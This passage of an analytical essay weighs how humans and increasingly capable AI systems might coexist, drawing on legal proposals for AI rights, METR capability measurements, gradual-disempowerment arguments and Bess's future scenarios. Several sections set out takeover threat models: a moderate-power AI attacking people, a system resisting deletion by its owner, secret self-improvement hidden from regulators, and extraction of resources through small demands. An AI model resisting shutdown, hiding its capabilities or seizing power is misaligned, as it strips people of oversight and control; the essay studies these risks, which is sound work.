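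Goldstein also suggests that limits on weapons would be easier to agree on if AI systems had physical bodies, especially partly biological ones, because the same weapons could then hurt both sides. That would work only if a system could not save a copy of itself and replace a damaged body. Companies would have little commercial reason to build systems so easy to injure. Giving AI systems their own territory would create a border, but the border would be of little use against scattered systems that had never moved there.

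## When machines do not stay at the human level

Contracts, treaties and limits on war depend on humans and AI systems being able to do each other roughly comparable amounts of good and harm. As Goldstein argues, this condition holds only while AI systems have roughly human power. Systems that keep improving will pass through that range, and how quickly they do so limits how long any arrangement between equals could last.

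Suppose that humans and AI systems can bargain seriously while the AI systems' combined power is between one tenth and ten times humanity's. If AI power relative to humanity's doubled every year, it would cross this range in less than seven years. If it doubled every four months, the crossing would take a little over two years, compared with the more than three years the European Union took to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law.

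Nobody can measure such a ratio, though researchers can measure how well AI systems do particular kinds of task, which is at best a clue to the systems' power.

### How fast AI systems are improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times how long people take to complete a large set of tasks. It then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds 50% of the time, which it calls the system's time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed the time horizon of the leading systems doubling every four months, which is an eightfold increase per year.

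A 50 per cent success rate is low for work that matters. If someone needed five such tasks done in a row and the failures were independent, all five would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time.

By the spring of 2026 the best systems had also reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents the new results and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The systems were weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

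The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one capabilities index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics, but Fable leads on software engineering, 167 to 164. The index is useful for comparing AI systems with each other, but no score on it marks the human level.

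Astra has beaten people on at least one test, ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar puzzle environments to measure how efficiently a player learns. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9 per cent and needed about half as many actions per level as human players. But that score relied on supporting software that rival developers could not use, and with the test's neutral software Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The test's organisers also point out that closed puzzles do not capture the complexity of the real world.

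Results from daily work are less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Ramez Naam, compares the forecasts with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that the systems manage much shorter tasks there than the test results suggest. He also finds that at OpenAI, the length of task they completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. Tests favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real research is messier. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, one of the leading companies, because it has published less.

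AI systems are likely to overtake people at different times in different kinds of work. This uneven progress would help keep trade going, since people could sell their judgment to systems that were better at mathematics. It would do less for safety, because a system that could not choose a good research question might still be able to shut down a power grid.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

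Progress could speed up if AI systems did more of the research that improves them. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 looking for evidence of this, with access to internal data and staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

The main finding is that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use. People still direct the research, mostly using AI as an assistant.

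The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

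The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much higher figure from Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model, who said that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, the company as a whole might work only about twice as fast, as it would if AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. Making that 55 per cent instantaneous would raise the overall gain only to about 2.2 times. Progress would speed up much more only if AI took over the remaining work, which might include waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next.

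Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that on a naive extrapolation AI systems could be improving themselves without human help in less than a year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months but has little confidence in that conclusion. METR's evidence supports planning for a short period of rough equality between humans and machines, but it doesn't show that the period will be short, because AI still contributes mainly through people who choose the problems and judge the results.

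### How people could lose influence while trade continues

Growing inequality would put a different strain on each arrangement:

| Arrangement | What supports it near the human level | What changes as AI systems pull ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Owners can check a system's work and switch it off | Owners sign off decisions they no longer understand |
| Trade under private-law rights | Each side has something to sell, and courts can collect fines | People's share of trade shrinks, and courts need AI systems to enforce their rulings |
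| Shared citizenship | Human voters and officials can follow the issues | Governments rely on AI advice even if AI systems cannot vote |
| A machine state | It needs foreign chips, fuel and technicians | It makes everything it needs and loses little in a blockade |
| A limited war | Each side can punish the other for breaking a limit | People can no longer punish a violation |

The first three could fail without any AI system breaking the law. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe how in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The economy and the state also need people's work, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and his colleagues think the second reason may matter more, although it is easy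 to overlook because every society so far has needed people's work.

People have money to spend mainly because firms need their labour, and that spending leads firms to make what people want. Wages account for about 60 per cent of American national income. If AI systems did the work, most of that money would no longer go to workers. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Firms must also pay taxes on human workers and give them legal protections, and neither requirement applies to software. Young people might stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would give firms even more reason to use AI.

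People could become richer throughout this process. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, all for people, and later produces 4,000, of which people receive 200. They would have twice as much as before but control only 5 per cent of spending, so most firms would cater to other buyers. Kulveit and his colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run firms, with 3,800 units to spend, outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

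According to the argument about culture, ideas have always needed human believers, so those that ruined their believers tended to die out with them. AI systems that wrote, recommended and read each other's work could keep such ideas going without people. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users wrote about it online, their posts became training data, and models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

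States would change for similar reasons. Some oil-rich governments can fund themselves with oil revenue and use it to buy the support of the groups they need, so they have less reason to listen to taxpayers. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also had AI systems to watch for unrest and police the streets, it would have less to fear from protests. Laws drafted by AI might become so complicated that citizens could not challenge them without an AI adviser.

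These changes could reinforce each other. If wages collapsed, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to the public. People would then depend on a government that no longer needed them, and the companies could spend their profits lobbying to reduce the tax. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so better training of individual systems would not prevent it. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

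### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. He argues that the account treats technology as the force that drives history and includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and sometimes change course. Borrowing a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, he compares technology to an open door that people can still decide whether to go through.

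Jedlička suggests that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a social singularity. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing, people who believe that AI is about to take over may act before it can. The recent attacks and threats over AI would be small early examples, and a broad political movement for regulation would be a more hopeful one.

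He is right that the disempowerment argument needs a better account of opposition. Kulveit and his colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they mostly list reasons why this would be difficult. Those reasons would become stronger with time. A strike works while employers need workers, and a mass protest works while the police are people who might refuse an order. Opposition is therefore most likely to succeed before people have lost much influence, but at that stage the danger is still easy to dismiss.

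The comparison with oil states also has an important exception in Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its taxpayers, if those institutions are in place first. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, police force and oil industry.

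### What property is worth to the weaker side

People who owned land and shares would keep them only as long as the stronger side gained from respecting their ownership. The bargaining model of war gives a rough estimate of how much they could keep. In the earlier example of two evenly matched sides, people could get up to 60 per cent of the resources. If AI systems had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 per cent of the resources, people could keep at most 2 per cent.

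AI systems could bring about this change through a series of small demands, such as lower taxes or cheaper electricity, without confiscating anything. Two per cent of a vastly larger economy might still give people a comfortable living, but they would have no way to insist on it.

Salib and Goldstein discuss a related doubt from the realist school of international relations, which holds that powerful states obey international law only when it suits them, because nobody can force them to. They reply that AI companies, judges and police officers do live under enforceable law, so changing the law changes what they do. This is a good answer for the early years, but it becomes weaker once AI systems do the policing.

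### When rights could make things worse

Private-law rights allow AI systems to grow rich, and a rich system can buy computers, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein therefore ask whether rights might cause the disaster they are supposed to prevent. They sort AI systems by power:

- People can control a **low-power** system indefinitely, with or without rights.
- A **moderate-power** system can threaten people, but it would suffer in a war and has something to gain from trade.
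- A **high-power** system has nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from them.

Rights make little difference for a high-power system, which would ignore them, or for a low-power one, which could not do much harm with its earnings. The danger is in giving rights to a moderate-power system that uses its earnings to become a high-power one. People would have had some chance of winning a war against it before then, but would have none afterward.

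Salib and Goldstein still think that rights would reduce the danger overall. In their model, a moderate-power system without rights would almost certainly attack, so rights can only prevent or delay the war. Their conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose people have an even chance of winning against a moderate-power system and no chance against a high-power one. If war is certain without rights, people lose half the time, and rights help as long as they bring the chance of a later, unwinnable war below 50 per cent. But if the chance of war without rights is only 20 per cent, people lose 10 per cent of the time, and rights help only if the chance of the later war is below 10 per cent.

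### Keeping the balance of power

Salib and Goldstein suggest two ways to stop a moderate-power system from becoming a high-power one. The first is to make its rights conditional on legal duties. Besides a ban on unsupervised self-improvement, the law could forbid AI systems from getting better at tasks where people still have an advantage. This would preserve trade, but people would have to give up the benefits of better AI in those fields. AI systems would also have to keep records of how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of their weights.

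Ordinary damages would be too small to enforce these duties, because a system that secretly becomes more powerful may harm nobody at the time. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how useful the violation was to the system. Suppose a forbidden upgrade is worth $1 million to a system, which would keep the benefit even if caught, and regulators detect one violation in ten. The fine would have to exceed $10 million to deter the upgrade. A system with only $2 million could not pay, so a court would have to threaten another penalty, such as a ban on doing business.

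The other way is to make people stronger. Peace depends on the balance between the two sides, so better human defences can help as much as weaker AI. One of the article's more alarming suggestions is a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced chips in an emergency. This would cut off a supply that AI systems depend on heavily, while most everyday computing would continue. The system might deter an attack, but people would have to protect it from accidents, sabotage and any government tempted to use it against a rival.

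People could also learn new skills that AI systems wanted to buy. AI systems would have an interest in telling them which skills those were, and perhaps in paying for the training, much as American firms invest in workers abroad. But people may not be able to retrain fast enough. Many American workers never recovered from losing their jobs to Chinese competition in the early 2000s, and AI could make skills obsolete faster than that competition did.

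### Too early or too late

Salib and Goldstein say that AI systems should have rights no later than when the first of them reaches moderate power. After that, a system that expects its owner to delete it can try to prevent this, and it might read a sudden offer of rights as a trick to gain time. Since nobody will know exactly when that point is near, they think it is safer to grant rights too early than too late.

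Granting rights early would also give later, stronger systems some evidence that people meant to cooperate, and so less reason to attack out of fear. People would be making a real sacrifice by letting a low-power system keep some of its earnings, because they could still force it to work for nothing.

The most obvious problem with giving an AI system rights early is that it may use them badly. Salib and Goldstein cite a report of a customer who talked a shop's chatbot into an 80 per cent discount on an £8,000 order. They compare such systems to children, whom the law often allows to cancel their contracts. They would wait to grant the rights until AI systems could reliably use them to their own advantage.

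A more serious worry is that rights may be hard to take back once AI systems own businesses and employ people. Salib and Goldstein answer that if AI systems did something truly frightening, people would quickly unite against them and the rights would not stop them from acting. This answer is in tension with their argument about signals, because the easier it is for people to withdraw the rights, the less an AI system can rely on having them. A peaceful system would also have to worry about losing everything it owned because of another system's crime. Laws that punished only the offender would reassure it more, but people might not follow those laws in a panic.

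Their claim that early rights are safe is also partly true by definition. If a system needed only some money to become dangerous, they would say it was never really low-power. This usage is reasonable, but it does little to help an official decide which kind of system is applying for a bank account. Limiting how much an AI system could own at first would reduce the harm from a mistake, but also weaken the signal.

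### Holding AI near the human level

The most direct way to preserve a balance is to stop AI systems from getting much stronger. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not.

Rivalry between countries would threaten a limit, just as it threatens a cap meant to avert a preventive war. In *Wisdom at the Brink*, a draft book on dangerous technologies, the historian Michael Bess (2018) explains why this rivalry may be worse for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country that goes from 5,000 warheads to 20,000 does not become four times as influential, because the first 5,000 could already destroy any enemy. But he expects each advance in AI to bring more power, so no country would ever have enough.

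Someone would also have to decide when an AI system had reached the limit. A recent disagreement at Anthropic shows how hard this can be. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

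This disagreement did not require anyone to lie, and Anthropic had no legal limit to stay under. If a treaty forbade research from going twice as fast as before, a company at 1.97 times the earlier speed would have good reason to choose the method that gave the lowest number. Inspectors would also need to see models that companies had not released. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, and its measured progress was faster when METR included its newest internal models.

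A limit on AI capabilities could still be valuable if it failed gradually. If it doubled the time AI systems took to cross the range in which bargaining works, from two years to four, legislatures would have a realistic chance to pass laws and correct early mistakes. Keeping AI near the human level permanently would require inspections that never failed in any country, and people would give up whatever stronger systems might have discovered.

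### Merging people with machines

People could try to keep up with AI instead of holding it back. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this idea. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect people to computers, and that by 2045 machine intelligence would vastly exceed all present human intelligence. He thought humanity would keep up because people would be part of that intelligence.

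Salib and Goldstein mention brain-computer interfaces as a more modest way to keep people useful. AI systems would have an incentive to develop these interfaces if they wanted to buy the work that enhanced people could do.

The advantage from a single improvement would not last long. If an implant tripled someone's abilities while AI systems doubled theirs every year, she would be back in her original position relative to them in about nineteen months. To keep pace she would need repeated upgrades, and the machine part would eventually do nearly all the thinking. Whether she would still be the same person is a difficult philosophical question. The balance of power would also depend on whether the machine part shared her goals. If it didn't, she would have a misaligned AI system in her own head.

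Her independence would be at risk even if the technology worked. The company that supplied the implant might be able to change it remotely, giving the company some of the power over her that a developer has over an AI system. Bess imagines a police state that uses such devices to monitor and alter people's minds, leaving nobody able to organise a rebellion.

Many people would be left out. Some could not afford the upgrades, some would refuse them for religious or personal reasons, and others might be unable to have them for medical reasons. The unenhanced would then compete with enhanced humans as well as AI systems in the labour market and in politics. They could not count on the enhanced to represent them, since people who thought and worked like machines might have more to gain from allying with AI. A government could provide free upgrades, but those who refused them would still fall behind.

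Bess presents the choice as a family argument in one of his stories. A man accepts genetic protection against cancer and drugs that keep him young, but he hesitates over a brain implant and technology that would let him adjust his emotions from moment to moment. He fears becoming a designed product, while his wife thinks these are good problems to have. The story shows how people might merge with machines gradually, through choices that each seem sensible, without ever deciding to do so.

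### Living with stronger minds

The remaining possibility is to accept that AI systems will become stronger and try to settle the terms in advance. Bess thinks this is hopeless if a machine improves itself explosively, because people would be completely at its mercy. He therefore imagines a slower path that leads to stable and obedient robots, which he calls Synthias. He describes life with them in two stories set a century from now:

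| | Rule by a hegemon (2114) | Cooperative coexistence (2119) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who controls the robots** | One political party, led by President Finwood | All humankind, through the United Nations |
| **How people take part** | They may criticise the government but cannot hold real elections | National delegations take turns on the Security Council |
| **What life is like** | A basic income, free education and no more global warming | A basic income, longer healthy lives and few threats to survival |
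| **What troubles people** | No checks on the ruling party | A feeling that they have become the machines' pets |

The first story's narrator, a retired engineer, is delighted with his comfortable life and dismisses the critics as ungrateful. Bess suggests that a very old woman in China who remembers the turmoil of the mid-twentieth century might agree with him, while a woman of the same age from a democracy would probably be appalled.

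Bess argues that a monopoly on power need not lead to tyranny. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to conquer the world, and Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the Soviet Union's control of Eastern Europe. But these examples show only what particular leaders did over a few years. A permanent monopoly would avoid tyranny only if every successor showed restraint as well. If each new leader had a 90 per cent chance of being decent, the chance of five decent leaders in a row would be only 59 per cent.

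Cooperative coexistence is safer in this respect because no single leader controls the robots, but it requires far more cooperation between countries than exists today. It also does not give people much more control. The narrator investigates illegal AI projects for the United Nations, and he admits that the Synthias detect these projects first. The Synthias also devise most of the world's laws and policies, which the human delegates debate and then adopt because the advice makes sense. This is close to the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and his colleagues describe, though in an unusually pleasant form.

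In both stories the robots formally obey people, so humans have settled the terms among themselves. Bess says he has no idea how engineers would achieve this obedience. Neither story shows how people would deal with a stronger mind that wanted something different.

Such a deal would run into the commitment problem. AI systems might keep to it for a while out of concern for their reputation. Beyond that, people would have to rely on the systems wanting to keep their word, which brings back the problem of training AI to have the right goals. People would also have to negotiate while they still had something to withhold. They would do well to ask for benefits that are hard to take back, such as knowledge of how to cure a disease, rather than an annual income that the AI systems could stop paying at any time.
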